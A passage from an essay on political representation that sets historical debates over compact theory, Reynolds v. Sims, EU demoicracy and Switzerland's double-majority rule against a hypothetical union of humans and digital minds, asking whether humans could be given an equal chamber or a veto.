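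Madison's Report defended this reasoning but narrowed its use. He argued that if no tribunal stands above the parties to a compact, they must be the final judges of a breach, even when the courts have approved it. He reserved interposition for breaches that were deliberate, plain and dangerous. In practice the two states mostly protested and asked the others to join them. *Contemporary Opinion of the Virginia and Kentucky Resolutions* reports that Maryland's House of Delegates turned Kentucky down by 58 votes to 14, calling its resolutions "highly improper". A year later Kentucky's legislators promised to "bow to the laws of the Union" while continuing to object, according to the text in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The Kentucky Resolutions, 1799*.

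It was still unclear whether one state could interpose alone. John C. Calhoun, then Vice President, argued anonymously that it could in the *South Carolina Exposition and Protest*, an 1828 committee report against that year's steep protective tariff. Under the procedure in his draft of the report, *Rough Draft of What is Called the South Carolina Exposition*, the state would call a convention, which could declare a federal law void within its borders. Congress would then have to abandon the disputed power or seek a constitutional amendment granting it. An amendment needed three quarters of the states, which in 1828 meant 18 of 24, so any seven could have upheld a single state's objection.

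Calhoun wrote that each state originally had a right to refuse any change in its political condition, but he conceded that it had "modified" this right by accepting the amendment rule. A state that gave up its individual veto over nearly all amendments is unlikely to have kept an unwritten veto over tariffs. He answered that the Supreme Court's power to strike down laws also rests on inference, and that the states kept every power they had not handed over. But he had also complained that letting the federal government alone judge the division of powers would destroy that division, while his own scheme would make a single aggrieved state the judge, at least until three quarters of the others overruled it.

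In his *Fort Hill Address* (1831), Calhoun presented the veto as the right Virginia had asserted. Madison disagreed in *Notes on Nullification* (1834), where he distinguished South Carolina's doctrine from the resolutions of 1798, which he read as giving the right of interposition to the states acting together. South Carolina had tried nullification in 1832, and no other state was willing to join it.

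The compact supports the Senate's equal vote much better than it supports Calhoun's veto. The proviso in Article V makes the equal vote one of the few matters on which each state keeps, in writing, its original right to refuse a change. A strict compact theorist can therefore defend Wyoming's two senators and reject nullification, on the ground that the founders agreed only to the equal vote.

The case for exit depends on different facts. When Virginia and New York ratified the Constitution, they declared that the people could resume the powers they had granted, though historians dispute whether this meant the people of a single state. Calhoun thought that a state that defied three quarters of the others would break the compact and dissolve its own tie to the union. The Supreme Court held in *Texas v. White* (1869) that a state could leave only through revolution or with the consent of the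 other states. A serious breach of an ordinary contract may release the injured party, whatever its share of the votes.

If humans and digital minds are the only two units, equal weight gives each a veto over every new law. Defenders of the US Senate can reply to critics that a small state is often outvoted. Defenders of a human chamber could not say this about humans, so they would need a stronger justification than the one needed for Wyoming's equal representation. The human veto would still be weaker than Calhoun's, because humans could not use it to suspend laws already in force.

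### How much of the theory depends on slavery

In its 1860 secession declaration, South Carolina treated the Constitution as a compact and accused the northern states of breaking it by their hostility to slavery. The connection between compact theory and slavery was older than that. The introduction to *South Carolina's Exposition and Protest Against the Tariff of 1828* argues that the state's concern about what a strong central government might do to slavery lay behind the quarrel over tariffs. A theory with this history deserves suspicion, particularly when it is used to argue that a national majority should leave a local one alone.

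Opponents of slavery used the same reasoning, however. In 1859 Wisconsin's legislature borrowed the language of the Kentucky Resolutions to defy a Supreme Court ruling that upheld the Fugitive Slave Act, under which federal officers returned people who had escaped from slavery. And the states did ratify separately, regardless of how anyone later used that fact.

Equal weight in the Senate came to protect slavery, though slavery did not decide the votes on the Senate in July 1787. By the 1840s the free states had a clear majority in the House, but the slave states still had half the Senate. In 1846 and 1847 the House voted to ban slavery from any territory taken from Mexico, and the Senate did not agree. As its defenders had promised, the equal chamber protected a minority, in this case one that wanted to hold other people as property.

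The premise of consent is the hardest to defend. Calhoun's committee described white South Carolinians as "the serfs of the system", whose labour paid the tariff. The census of 1830 counted more than half of the state's inhabitants as enslaved. Those people had no vote for the convention of 1788 and would have had none for the one Calhoun proposed. If the party to the compact is a people in its highest sovereign capacity, as Madison held, a convention chosen by a minority of the inhabitants had a poor claim to speak for it. The same objection applies, though less severely, to the other founding states, nearly all of which excluded women and many poorer men.

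A defender can reply that the states now let almost all adult citizens vote, and that their standing rests on this present self-government. This is reasonable, but it gives up much of the appeal to the founding, because equal weight then depends on whether the members of a union are distinct, self-governing peoples today.

### A union of several peoples

Some theorists of the European Union take this approach and call the EU a "demoicracy", from *demoi*, Greek for "peoples". The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs coined the term to criticise the primacy of national peoples over the union as a whole (Parodi 2018). Other writers then adopted it as an ideal. *European Demoicracy and Its Crisis* (Nicolaïdis 2013) defines it as a union of peoples "who govern together but not as one", and treats those peoples both as states and as citizens.

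*The case for demoicracy in the European Union* (Cheneval and Schimmelfennig 2013) argues that critics of the EU's "democratic deficit" measure the EU against a standard designed for a nation-state with a single people. In the paper's model, both citizens and peoples have claims. Each people decides whether to enter or leave the union and keeps control over the basic rules, while citizens and peoples share in making ordinary law. *Demoi-cracy in the European Union* (Cheneval, Lavenex and Schimmelfennig 2015) restricts the model to unions of democratic states, a condition South Carolina would not have met in 1828.

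Demoicracy also avoids binding people to a deal their ancestors made. A member's standing comes from its continuing self-government, so a country that joined in 2013 has the same standing as one that signed the first treaties. Continued membership is some evidence of consent because members have the right to leave, but the evidence is weak where leaving would be ruinous.

The theory gives only qualified support to equal weight. Requiring every member's consent to a treaty change treats the peoples as equals, but their shares in ordinary lawmaking need not be equal. The theory's supporters also disagree about where final authority lies. The legal scholar Schütze contrasts Richard Bellamy's version, which leaves sovereignty with the nations, and Cheneval's, which he classes as supranational. Schütze proposes a federal alternative with two kinds of majority.

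A sceptic may ask why Luxembourg's citizens form a people with a veto over the treaties while Bavaria's do not, though Bavarians are about twenty times as numerous and have their own parliament. Demoicrats can define a people as a body of citizens with working democratic institutions, whatever their ancestry or language, but Bavaria seems to meet that definition too. The remaining difference is that Luxembourg is a sovereign state and Bavaria is part of one, which reflects how European borders developed. That may be a good practical reason to treat them differently, but it is hard to present as a principle of justice.

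Others doubt that the arrangement is stable, because the union looks like an alliance if each people has the final say and like a federation if a people can be overruled. The usual reply is that different subjects can have different rules, with unanimity for the treaties and majority votes for most legislation. The EU has worked roughly this way for decades, which is a fair answer to the claim that nothing between an alliance and a federal state can last.

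It is harder to justify letting half a million Maltese block a treaty change that 84 million Germans want. A demoicrat can say that a refusal leaves the existing treaty in place and gives Malta no power to govern Germany. The larger group may also be able to go ahead separately. After Britain refused to amend the treaties during the euro crisis in 2011, 25 of the 27 members signed a new agreement on budget rules outside EU law. A digital majority blocked by a human veto could do something similar only if it could act without the humans and leave their situation unchanged.

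In a summary of their argument, Cheneval and Schimmelfennig acknowledge a weakness, which is that member states ratify treaties by different methods. Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty in a 2008 referendum and approved it in a second one the following year. The other 26 members, including France and the Netherlands, whose voters had rejected a similar treaty in 2005, left the decision to their parliaments.

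## The case that only persons are owed equal weight

Defenders of the national theory see a union as one political society and its units as districts. According to Madison, William Samuel Johnson of Connecticut warned on 29 June 1787 that the controversy would be endless while one side considered the states districts of a single society and the small states' side considered them separate societies.

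If states are districts, Delaware itself has no claim to a vote. Laws help or harm people, and a state has no interests beyond those of the people who live in it or care about it. Everyone who must obey a law has a claim to a say in it, and because people are equals, their claims are equal. A senate in which Wyoming has as many members as California gives a Wyoming resident's claim more than sixty times the weight of a Californian's because of where they live. National theorists can value state governments highly and still deny that a state boundary is a reason to give one person more power than another over the laws they share.

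### For men or for states

In a speech on 30 June, which the Quill Project reprints from Madison's notes, James Wilson asked the delegates whether they were forming a government "for men, or for the imaginary beings called States". On the estimates the convention used, seven of the thirteen states held 24 parts in 90 of the population, so equal votes would let little more than a quarter of the people obstruct the rest.

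Wilson exaggerated when he called the states "imaginary." They had courts and debts, and he also called them necessary and valuable parts of a good system. But his argument doesn't depend on states being unreal. Even if a church matters enormously to its members, a legislature can count those members without giving the church its own vote.

Wilson's case was stronger because the proposed government would routinely act on individuals, so individuals rather than states needed a say in it. Madison had explained on 19 June, in another extract from the Quill Project, that a federal government was supposed to act on people collectively, as states, although even the existing Congress acted on individuals in cases such as piracy.

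Madison's speech of 29 June on the nature of the states is less reliable evidence, because he may have added to it after the convention. Hazzard (2019), in *Bilder and Doubts Over Madison's Notes*, reports the historian Mary Sarah Bilder's view that Madison later replaced five sheets of his notes covering sessions in late June and July, including the sheet that contains this speech. Bilder bases this view on the paper of the five sheets, which differs from that of the surrounding notes.

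Oliver Ellsworth replied to Wilson that an equal vote in one branch would only save the few from destruction by the many, without letting the minority rule, just as the House of Lords could defend its rights by rejecting bills from the Commons. Wilson had already granted that a majority of states could not pass a law against the wishes of a majority of the people, but he said this removed only half the objection. He argued that governments fail by doing too little as well as too much, and that weakness was the fault the convention had met to cure.

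According to the Quill Project, Madison added that a majority of states could use a veto to extort measures from the majority of the people, as well as to obstruct what that majority wanted. The Senate would also have some powers it could use without the other branch. A human chamber could likewise refuse to pass a budget until digital minds agreed to something unrelated, even if its founders had meant the veto only for defense.

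### Hamilton on vetoes

Alexander Hamilton developed the argument against vetoes in *The Federalist 22*, published in December 1787. He was criticizing the existing Congress, where each state had one vote. He named seven states that made up a majority of the thirteen but held less than a third of the people. The most important decisions needed nine states, but he could also name nine that held less than half the population. He called it "logical legerdemain" to argue that sovereigns are equal and that a majority of states is therefore a majority of "confederated America". He predicted that the larger states would eventually refuse to take their laws from the smaller ones.

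The essay defending equal votes in the Senate appeared two months later under the same pen name. The two essays conflict less than they seem to, because the Senate cannot make law without the House. That may be partly why the large states have never revolted, though Hamilton predicted they would. But his attack on minority vetoes applies directly to the Senate.

Hamilton thought that requiring more than a majority only looked like a safeguard. Public business has to go forward, so when a stubborn minority can stop it, the majority must accept the minority's terms. Because some states often failed to attend Congress, Delaware and Rhode Island, with about a sixtieth of the population, had several times been able to halt its business. A veto also makes corruption cheaper. If peace requires two thirds of the votes rather than a majority, a foreign power that wants to keep a country at war has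 to bribe fewer members to block it.

In the running example, humans are a thousandth of the population, a far smaller minority than the one Hamilton complained about. A company that wanted to stop a law would need to win over only half the members of a human chamber, even if all 8 trillion digital minds supported the law. Hamilton overlooked how much a veto can matter to people who would otherwise lose everything. He was right that it harms the rest of the population, partly by blocking good laws.

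### Whose constitution it was

Hamilton ended the essay with a separate complaint that only state legislatures had ratified the Articles of Confederation. This had encouraged some people to claim that a legislature could repeal its ratification. He wanted the new government to rest on "the consent of the people". Over the next two centuries, national and compact theorists mainly disputed whether the government rested on that consent.

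Chief Justice John Marshall took up the question in the U.S. Supreme Court's *M'Culloch v. Maryland* (1819), after Maryland tried to tax the Bank of the United States. The state's lawyers argued that sovereign states had delegated the federal government's powers. Marshall spent about twenty pages refuting this argument, by Papenfuse's count in *Research Notes and Documents*.

Marshall had to explain why the people ratified the Constitution state by state if they were acting as one people. He answered, in the text on the University of Chicago Press site, that they had assembled in their several states, "and where else should they have assembled?" Meeting in separate states did not make their decision an act of the state governments. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the Constitution belongs to the state legislatures, but it is less effective against Madison's version of the compact,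 in which the parties are the peoples of the states. Marshall himself conceded that nobody would dream of "compounding the American people into one common mass".

Daniel Webster, a senator from Massachusetts, gave a better answer in January 1830, when he debated Robert Hayne of South Carolina, who defended a state's right to resist federal laws. In the speech excerpted in *The Webster Hayne Debate Part 2*, Webster said that Hayne's language of compact fitted the old Confederation exactly, but that the people had found it inadequate and replaced it with "the People's Constitution". Hayne had compared the states to sovereign nations, whose quarrels no court can decide. According to Constituting America's *The Great Debates*, Webster replied that the comparison failed because the Constitution had created a government and was not a treaty.

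Webster went further in his 1833 answer to Calhoun. He allowed that a government may begin with an agreement, but argued that the agreement is fulfilled and ends once the government is set up, leaving a government that deals directly with individuals. On this account, a national theorist can accept that thirteen separate peoples consented between 1787 and 1790 and still deny that they remain separate parties today. The argument's weak point is Article V, which keeps one term of the original bargain in force for each state separately.

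Abraham Lincoln denied that the states had even begun as independent bodies. In his message to Congress of 4 July 1861, he claimed that "the Union is older than any of the States", arguing that the colonies had joined together before they declared independence and that the Union had then made them into states. This is plausible for the states that Congress later formed out of federal territory, but Texas had been an independent republic, as Lincoln acknowledged. His history is debatable for the original thirteen, since several colonies had adopted constitutions before July 1776, and Rhode Island and North Carolina were outside the new Union for a time after 1788.

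The Supreme Court rejected secession in *Texas v. White* (1869), but its opinion described "an indestructible Union, composed of indestructible States". States may therefore be protected from abolition even though they can't secede. In *U.S. Term Limits v. Thornton* (1995), Justice Stevens argued for the majority that Arkansas could not have reserved a power to set qualifications for Congress, because no state had such a power before Congress existed. He also wrote that members of Congress owe their primary allegiance to the people of the nation.

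These authorities were deciding who had created federal power and whether a state could resist it. None of them held that every American must have equal weight in Congress. A single people could found a government by common consent and still give it a chamber in which people have unequal weight. A national theorist who wants to rule that out must add the premise that each person has a right to equal weight whatever the founders chose.

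### *Reynolds v. Sims*

The Supreme Court adopted that premise for state legislatures in a case from Alabama. The state's constitution required the legislature to reapportion seats every ten years, but it had not done so since 1901. By 1960 the population had grown from 1.8 million to 3.2 million, with nearly all the growth in urban counties. Jefferson County, which includes Birmingham, had one state senator for 634,864 people, while Lowndes County had one for 15,417. Districts with a quarter of the state's population elected a majority of the Senate.

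Voters from Jefferson County sued in 1961, and the legislature responded with two plans. One would have given each of the 67 counties one senator and distributed the lower house partly by population. Supporters could say they were copying Congress. The 34 smallest counties together had fewer people than Jefferson County, but they would have elected a majority of the Senate.

In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state must apportion both houses of its legislature substantially by population. "Legislators represent people, not trees or acres," Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote for the Court. He compared giving one senator to a district with a tenth of the usual population to passing a law that multiplied its residents' votes by ten. The effect is the same, he argued, and nobody would think such a law constitutional.

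Warren rejected the federal analogy for several reasons. The original constitutions of 36 states based both houses wholly or mainly on population. In 1787, the year of the Philadelphia convention, the Northwest Ordinance required proportional representation in territorial legislatures, which suggests that the founders did not regard the Senate as a model for other bodies. The Senate came from a compromise among formerly independent states, and the union might not have formed without it. Counties, by contrast, were never sovereign. A state creates them to help carry out its work and can freely change their powers or boundaries.

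The Court decided cases from six states that day. According to Encyclopedia.com's entry on *Reynolds v. Sims*, the votes were 8 to 1 in four of them and 6 to 3 in the other two. In 1968 the Court extended the rule to local government in a case about the commissioners of Midland County, Texas.

### What the federal analogy would have to show

Under this reasoning, a chamber may cite the federal Senate as a precedent only if its units governed themselves before they joined and accepted a common government in return for equal votes. Alabama's counties had done neither. A human chamber would have to meet the same test, which is hard because humans have never governed themselves as a single unit.

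Most American states would also fail a test of prior independence. Warren admitted that almost three quarters of them had never been independent, but said his conclusion still held because what mattered was how the system began. The system's origin explains why the United States has an equal Senate, but not why Wyoming, which Congress organised out of federal territory, should benefit from a concession made to Delaware.

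The Court could have relied more heavily on the legal difference between states and counties. Alabama can merge two counties without their consent, but Congress cannot merge Wyoming into Colorado unless both states agree. A test based on this difference would entitle Wyoming, but not Jefferson County, to equal representation as a unit. As a moral test, though, it is nearly circular, because a group would deserve protection only if the law already gave it some.

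The Court also had no choice about the federal Senate, since the Constitution gives every state equal votes there. The distinction between states and counties allowed Warren to apply his principle everywhere else. Someone who accepts the principle as a matter of justice, and doesn't have to interpret the Constitution, has good reason to think the Senate violates that principle too. Under national theory, the Senate is not a good precedent, even if the history of 1787 excuses it.

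### *Lucas* and the limits of consent

Colorado's case was harder because its voters had chosen the unequal chamber. In November 1962 they voted 305,700 to 172,725 for a plan with a House based on population and a Senate that favoured rural areas. Under this plan, counties with about a third of the population could elect a majority of the Senate. It won in every county, including the ones it disadvantaged. Voters rejected a second plan that would have based both houses largely on population.

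In *Lucas v. Forty-Fourth General Assembly of Colorado* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an apportionment plan that Colorado's voters had approved. Chief Justice Warren doubted that the voters had a fair choice, since the alternative they rejected would have kept at-large elections in large counties, which required each Denver resident to vote for eight senators. But his main argument, which would apply even to a fair referendum, was that a majority cannot vote away an individual's right to an equal vote, any more than it can vote away freedom of speech.

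Justice Potter Stewart dissented, saying that nobody had lost the right to vote and that he could not see how a Californian was less of a citizen than a Nevadan because each state had two senators. He asked why there should be districts at all if residence was irrelevant. Equal districts can also produce minority rule, because a party that wins just over half the votes in just over half the districts can control the legislature with about 26 per cent of the vote.

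Stewart's arithmetic is correct, but in equal districts the 26 per cent of voters who could elect a majority might live anywhere and might lose the next election, whereas in Alabama the same counties had the advantage every time. His better argument was for a looser test, under which a state could adopt any rational plan that did not systematically frustrate the will of the majority. He thought Colorado's plan passed because the three main urban areas still elected 20 of the 39 senators. A human chamber would almost certainly fail even this test, because its purpose would be to let a tiny minority frustrate a settled majority.

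Warren's argument also applies to Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion that humans might be secure if most digital minds wanted to protect them. If 90 per cent of the 8 trillion digital minds voted to create a human chamber, the remaining 800 billion, a hundred times the number of humans, would not have agreed to give up equal weight. On Warren's reasoning, the majority could not give it up for them.

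The judges who first upheld the Colorado plan replied that petitioners with signatures equal to 8 per cent of the votes in the last election for secretary of state could put an amendment on the ballot, and that every vote in that referendum would count the same. An unequal senate seems much less objectionable if voters with equal votes can abolish it at any time. But a chamber that the digital majority could abolish at any time would protect humans only while that majority wished them well.

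### Dahl's objections

The political scientist Robert Dahl used the argument against the federal Senate in *How Democratic Is the American Constitution?* (2001). He asked readers to imagine that they had one vote and a friend in a neighbouring town had seventeen. If the two swapped homes, they would also swap voting power. He pointed out that something similar happens when a Californian on the shore of Lake Tahoe moves a few miles into Nevada. The person gains voting power, though nothing about them has changed that could justify it.

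Dahl also asked what the people of small states need protection from. They have the same constitutional rights as everyone else, and their states keep their own powers. If a minority deserves extra votes because it is vulnerable, the residents of small states are an odd choice, since racial minorities and the poor have usually been in more danger. Dahl had argued in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) that the Senate helps a minority only if its members happen to live in thinly populated states. Stewart cited that book in his *Lucas* dissent as evidence that theorists had never agreed on one account of representation.

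These objections are convincing against the Senate as a protector of minorities, but weaker against a human chamber. Such a chamber would protect a whole group that has its own interests and that no one could join or leave by moving house. Dahl's complaint that the Senate picks its beneficiaries arbitrarily would not apply, though the complaint that some persons count for more than others still would, in full.

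National theorists usually prefer to protect minorities by giving everyone the same rights. In the Quill Project text, Rufus King told the convention he was astonished that delegates were ready to give up a government that secured every man's rights for "the phantom of State sovereignty". Warren thought that if fair votes had come earlier, the country could have solved most of its racial problems through politics instead of the courts. *Reynolds Reconsidered* (2011) finds this appealing but only partly supported by the political process school, whose members think courts should mainly keep the channels of political change open. Many Black southerners could not vote before 1965, and reapportionment alone would have done little for them.

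Equal votes help a minority that can tip the balance between larger groups, but humans with a thousandth of the vote could seldom do that. They would depend on equal rights, and on judges and officials who enforced those rights even when an almost entirely digital electorate disagreed. A national theorist can point out that a human chamber would depend on the same judges and officials, since they would have to refuse to enforce any law it rejected.

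### A second look at hasty laws

A national theorist might still defend an equal senate by arguing that it benefits everyone. Majorities make mistakes when they are angry or in a hurry, and a second chamber gives them time to reconsider. This defence treats equal representation only as a convenient way to create a chamber that differs from the first, not as something states are owed.

In *Reynolds*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the purpose of a second chamber but not the need to represent units equally in it. Warren wrote that a second house exists mainly to ensure careful consideration and prevent rash action, and that a state can make its two houses differ in other ways. One could have longer terms, fewer members or larger districts. Wilson and Madison opposed equal votes for states in the Senate but did not object to a second chamber.

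Equal units are badly suited to catching hasty decisions. A union might have one state of 6 million people and four states of 1 million each. Everyone in the large state supports one bill, and nobody else does. A second bill has the support of everyone in the four small states and 2 million people in the large one. Each bill therefore has the support of 6 million of the union's 10 million people. If senators follow their states' majorities, the first bill loses by four states to one and the second wins by the same margin. The result would be the same even if the people had debated the first bill for ten years and thought of the second only last week.

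A defender could answer that the first bill deserves to fail because its support comes from only one place. That may justify requiring support in several regions, but it has nothing to do with haste and treats regional agreement as valuable in itself. A national theorist could accept the requirement only by showing that it serves individuals everywhere, including the 6 million who lost.

Haste might be a danger in a society with digital minds, since some could think and organise much faster than humans. A waiting period between a bill's introduction and the final vote would give humans time to read it and object. So would a second chamber with long terms, elected by humans and digital minds on equal terms. Both would slow the digital majority without giving any human more than one vote, though a majority that still wanted the law after the wait could pass it.

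## The case for requiring two majorities: people and cantons in Switzerland

Compact theorists put the claims of units before those of persons, and national theorists do the reverse. A third view is that neither should prevail alone, at least when a country changes its basic rules. On this view, a majority of citizens may govern from day to day but needs wider agreement to change those rules. Switzerland has required a majority of both voters and cantons for constitutional amendments since 1848, and the Swiss call the cantonal majority the *Ständemehr*.

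### Calhoun's concurrent majority

The most developed theory of this kind comes from Calhoun, who kept working on the problem after nullification failed. His *Disquisition on Government*, published in 1851, a year after he died, argues that elections make rulers answer to the majority but don't stop the majority from exploiting everyone else. Under any system of taxing and spending, some people receive more than they pay, at the expense of others who pay more than they receive. Those who gain will want higher taxes, and they can have them if they win elections. A written constitution won't stop them, because the winners also decide what it means.

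Calhoun concluded that to defend itself, each major interest in a society needs either its own share in making the laws or a veto over them. He distinguished the numerical majority, an ordinary majority of voters, from the concurrent majority, which requires a majority within each interest. In his view it is "the negative power which makes the constitution", while the positive power only makes the government.

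The obvious objection to requiring two majorities is deadlock. Calhoun answered that people who must either agree or go without government will compromise, as jurors do when the law requires a unanimous verdict. He also pointed to Poland, which lasted for more than two centuries even though a single member could halt its parliament. Poland is a weak example, since foreign powers bribed members to use their vetoes and eventually divided the country among themselves. The comparison with juries is also weak, because jurors want to go home, while a group that benefits from the existing law loses nothing when the legislature fails to agree.

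Calhoun also never satisfactorily explained which interests deserve a veto. South Carolina's enslaved majority had a more urgent interest in its laws than anyone, yet he gave them no voice. He held that liberty was a reward peoples had to earn, which let the existing rulers decide who had earned it.

The Swiss rule is milder than Calhoun's because no single canton has a veto. With only two units, each would have one, so a double majority of humans and digital minds would be a concurrent majority in Calhoun's sense. A constitution could get closer to the Swiss rule by dividing humanity and digital minds into ten units each and requiring eleven of the twenty to approve a proposal. That would make deadlock less likely, but if all ten digital units supported a proposal, they would need to win over only one human unit.

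### The settlement of 1848

Seven Catholic and conservative cantons formed a defensive league, the Sonderbund, in 1845. They feared that the liberal and mostly Protestant cantons would interfere in their religious affairs and centralise the country. The other cantons sent an army to dissolve the league in November 1847. They won in less than a month, and about a hundred people died in the war.

The victors then drafted a constitution. Some radicals wanted a single chamber elected by population, while the small cantons wanted to keep the old federal assembly, in which each canton had one vote. The drafters settled on two chambers, partly on the American model, and required a majority of both voters and cantons for any later amendment. This gave the defeated cantons some assurance that the winners could not keep rewriting the constitution with a popular majority alone.

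The constitution won 72.8 per cent of the vote and 15.5 of the 22 cantonal votes in the summer of 1848, but five of the seven Sonderbund cantons voted no. Lucerne accepted it only by counting people who did not vote as supporters, and Fribourg's cantonal parliament decided without asking the voters. The constitution also bound the cantons that had rejected it, although the 1815 treaty uniting the cantons contained no procedure for amendment.

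The winning side in Switzerland thus chose to grant the guarantee, whereas the American one was a condition of union. The losing side had no army left and could not insist on anything. The winners gave it a protected position partly because they wanted a country that the losers could live in, and partly because several small Protestant cantons had fought on the winning side and stood to gain from the same rule. This is a mildly hopeful precedent for humans, since it shows that a majority may grant such a guarantee when it no longer has to. But the two sides in Switzerland were neighbours who expected to need each other, and the majority included small cantons of its own.

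The protection was also incomplete, because the Sonderbund cantons had 7 of the 22 votes and needed 11 to block an amendment. They found allies in 1872, when French-speaking opponents of centralisation joined them against a completely revised constitution. According to Swissvotes, a database of federal votes, 49.49 per cent of voters supported it, and it lost among the cantons by 13 to 9. Parliament made concessions to the French speakers, and a second version passed in 1874 with 63.21 per cent of the vote. Valais, a former Sonderbund canton, still voted against it by more than five to one.

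### How the count works

Every amendment to the federal constitution needs both majorities, whether parliament or a citizens' petition proposed it. Ordinary federal laws go to a referendum only if 50,000 voters or eight cantons ask for one, and then need only a popular majority. According to *Rechtliche Aspekte des Pakets Schweiz–EU (Bilaterale III)* (2026), a fact sheet from the Bundesrat, the seven-member federal government, Switzerland needs both majorities to join a supranational community or an organisation for collective security. Other important treaties need only a popular majority, and only if someone forces a referendum.

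The cantons' vote on constitutional amendments gives them more influence than one might expect, because the Swiss constitution is so detailed. Citizens can petition for a constitutional amendment but not for an ordinary law, so the constitution has come to include many specific provisions. It even sets maximum rates of value added tax (VAT), and the federal government's power to collect VAT and federal income tax expires at the end of 2035 unless both majorities renew it. A human veto over constitutional change would similarly protect only what the constitution contained.

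Officials count the same ballots once for the whole country and once canton by canton, and each canton's vote goes to whichever side won there. A canton that splits 51 to 49 counts as much as one that splits 90 to 10. Twenty cantons have one vote each. The other six have half a vote each because they descend from cantons that divided: Obwalden and Nidwalden, Basel-Stadt and Basel-Landschaft, and the two Appenzells. The total is 23, up from 22 before Jura became a canton in 1979. A proposal that gets 11.5 votes fails, because a tie is not a majority.

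The smallest minority that could block an amendment would live in the fourteen cantons that can reach 11.5 votes with the fewest inhabitants. These cantons had about 1.57 million of Switzerland's 8.96 million residents at the end of 2023, or 17.5 per cent. If just over half the voters in each of them voted no and everyone else voted yes, the amendment would fail with about 91 per cent in favour. This assumes that the same proportion of residents votes everywhere.

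No real vote has come close to that, because the fourteen cantons seldom agree. The smallest minority ever to block an amendment was 44.6 per cent, in 1970. The fourteen include rural, conservative Schwyz as well as Neuchâtel and the city of Basel. In November 2026 the Swiss rejected a rise in VAT to pay for pensions. cash.ch's *AHV-Zusatzfinanzierung wird Volk und Ständen abgelehnt* reports that only Neuchâtel and Basel-Stadt were in favour, while almost 69 per cent of voters in Schwyz were against.

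### The record since 1866

The cantons have defeated a popular majority ten times.

| Date | Proposal | Voters in favour | Cantons for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January 1866 | Federal power over weights and measures | 50.4% | 9.5–12.5 |
| 13 March 1955 | Protection of tenants and consumers (citizens' initiative) | 50.2% | 7–15 |
| 15 November 1970 | Federal finances | 55.4% | 9–13 |
| 4 March 1973 | Education | 52.8% | 10.5–11.5 |
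| 2 March 1975 | Management of the economy | 52.8% | 11–11 |
| 27 February 1983 | Energy policy | 50.9% | 11–12 |
| 12 June 1994 | Support for culture | 51.0% | 11–12 |
| 12 June 1994 | Easier naturalisation for young foreigners | 52.8% | 10–13 |
| 3 March 2013 | Family policy | 54.3% | 10–13 |
| 29 November 2020 | Responsible business (citizens' initiative) | 50.7% | 8.5–14.5 |

Ten defeats are few among the several hundred votes that have needed both majorities, but eight of them came in the half-century after 1970. The Swiss vote on more amendments than they used to, and the differences in population between cantons have grown.

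Several of these defeats proved temporary. Voters and cantons accepted a revised version of the finance proposal in 1971, an article on the economy in 1978 and one on energy in 1990. A new text on education won every canton in 2006, and a narrower proposal on naturalisation, limited to the grandchildren of immigrants, passed in 2017. These later votes are the best evidence for the view that requiring a majority of cantons makes the popular majority seek broader agreement, though they also show that reaching it can take a generation.

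The opposite has happened at least four times, with most cantons in favour and most voters against. Voters rejected a 1910 initiative for proportional elections to the lower house, a 1957 article on civil defence, and a 2002 initiative to restrict asylum, which 49.9 per cent supported. In 2016 an initiative against higher taxes on married couples won 16.5 cantonal votes but only 49.2 per cent of voters. The Federal Supreme Court annulled that result in 2019 because the government had badly understated how many couples paid the higher tax. A later initiative on the same subject failed on both counts in November 2026, with 58.88 per cent of voters and 20.5 cantonal votes against it, according to Libnanews' *Mehrwertsteuererhöhung für AVS scheitert in Kantonen*. Voters therefore also have a veto over the cantons, and they have used it to stop measures that small rural cantons wanted.

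### Child care in 2013 and company liability in 2020

The family article of 2013 would have required the cantons to provide enough child care for parents to combine work and family life, and allowed the federal government to step in if they failed. Both chambers of parliament approved it. The Swiss People's Party, the largest party on the right, campaigned against it, warning of children raised by the state. French-speaking Switzerland, Italian-speaking Ticino and Zurich voted yes, and most of rural German-speaking Switzerland voted no.

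The proposal had already passed the Council of States, where each full canton has two seats and each half-canton one. The cantons' representatives had approved a measure that voters in most cantons then rejected. Anyone designing a guarantee for humans would have to choose between consulting their representatives and consulting them directly, and the Swiss case shows that the two methods can produce opposite results.

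The responsible business initiative of 2020 would have made companies based in Switzerland liable in Swiss courts for human rights abuses and environmental damage by firms they controlled abroad, unless they could show they had taken proper care. It won the popular vote by fewer than 40,000 votes out of about 2.6 million, but failed because the nine cantons in favour had only 8.5 cantonal votes, despite containing nearly three fifths of the population. Instead, a weaker law that parliament had passed as an alternative took effect. It mostly required companies to report on their conduct.

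Asking the cantons to consent to the family article made obvious sense, because it would have given them a new duty and the federal government a power to enforce it. The business initiative took nothing from the cantons, and that difference matters for the theory. The initiative divided voters over stricter rules for companies, and the opponents won because they were the majority in more cantons.

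### The dispute over the European treaties

Supporters and opponents of closer ties with the EU are arguing about which majorities a vote on the issue should require. The government has negotiated a set of agreements known as Bilaterals III. The main part would stabilise Switzerland's access to the EU's single market in return for a commitment to keep adopting relevant EU law. Parliament decides whether the agreements need only a majority of voters or also a majority of cantons.

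The difference could decide the outcome. Blick's *Ständerat will Ständemehr beim EU-Deal!* estimates that, in practice, a proposal needs about 55 per cent of the popular vote to carry the cantons. This fits the 2002 vote to join the United Nations, which passed with 54.6 per cent of voters and 12 of the 23 cantonal votes, the minimum needed. The hurdle is higher only for proposals that do better in the cities. In 2014 an initiative to limit immigration carried 14.5 cantons with just 50.3 per cent of voters.

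The government maintains that the agreements do not involve joining a supranational community and so need no cantonal majority. It adds that 75.3 per cent of voters rejected a compulsory referendum on all important treaties in 2012. It accepts that parliament may make an exception for a treaty that would seriously alter the country's internal structure or reorient its foreign policy, but thinks the new agreements do neither. Parliament made such an exception three times under the previous constitution, most recently in 1992, when voters and cantons rejected membership of the European Economic Area. Of the 26 cantonal governments, 15 agreed with the government's choice of procedure.

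Supporters of the cantonal majority reply that Switzerland would be taking on EU rules without a member's say in making them, and that so large a change needs the cantons' consent. In May 2026, a committee of the Council of States proposed a way around the legal difficulty. Marjanović (2026) explains in *EU deal before the ballot box* that the committee wanted to write approval of the agreements into the constitution, which would make both majorities compulsory. The amendment would also have removed any conflict with an existing article on immigration. The government, the Federal Council, objected in *‘Constitutional amendment concerning Bilaterals III’ parliamentary initiative* (2026) that nobody had approved a treaty this way before and that future parliaments might do the same.

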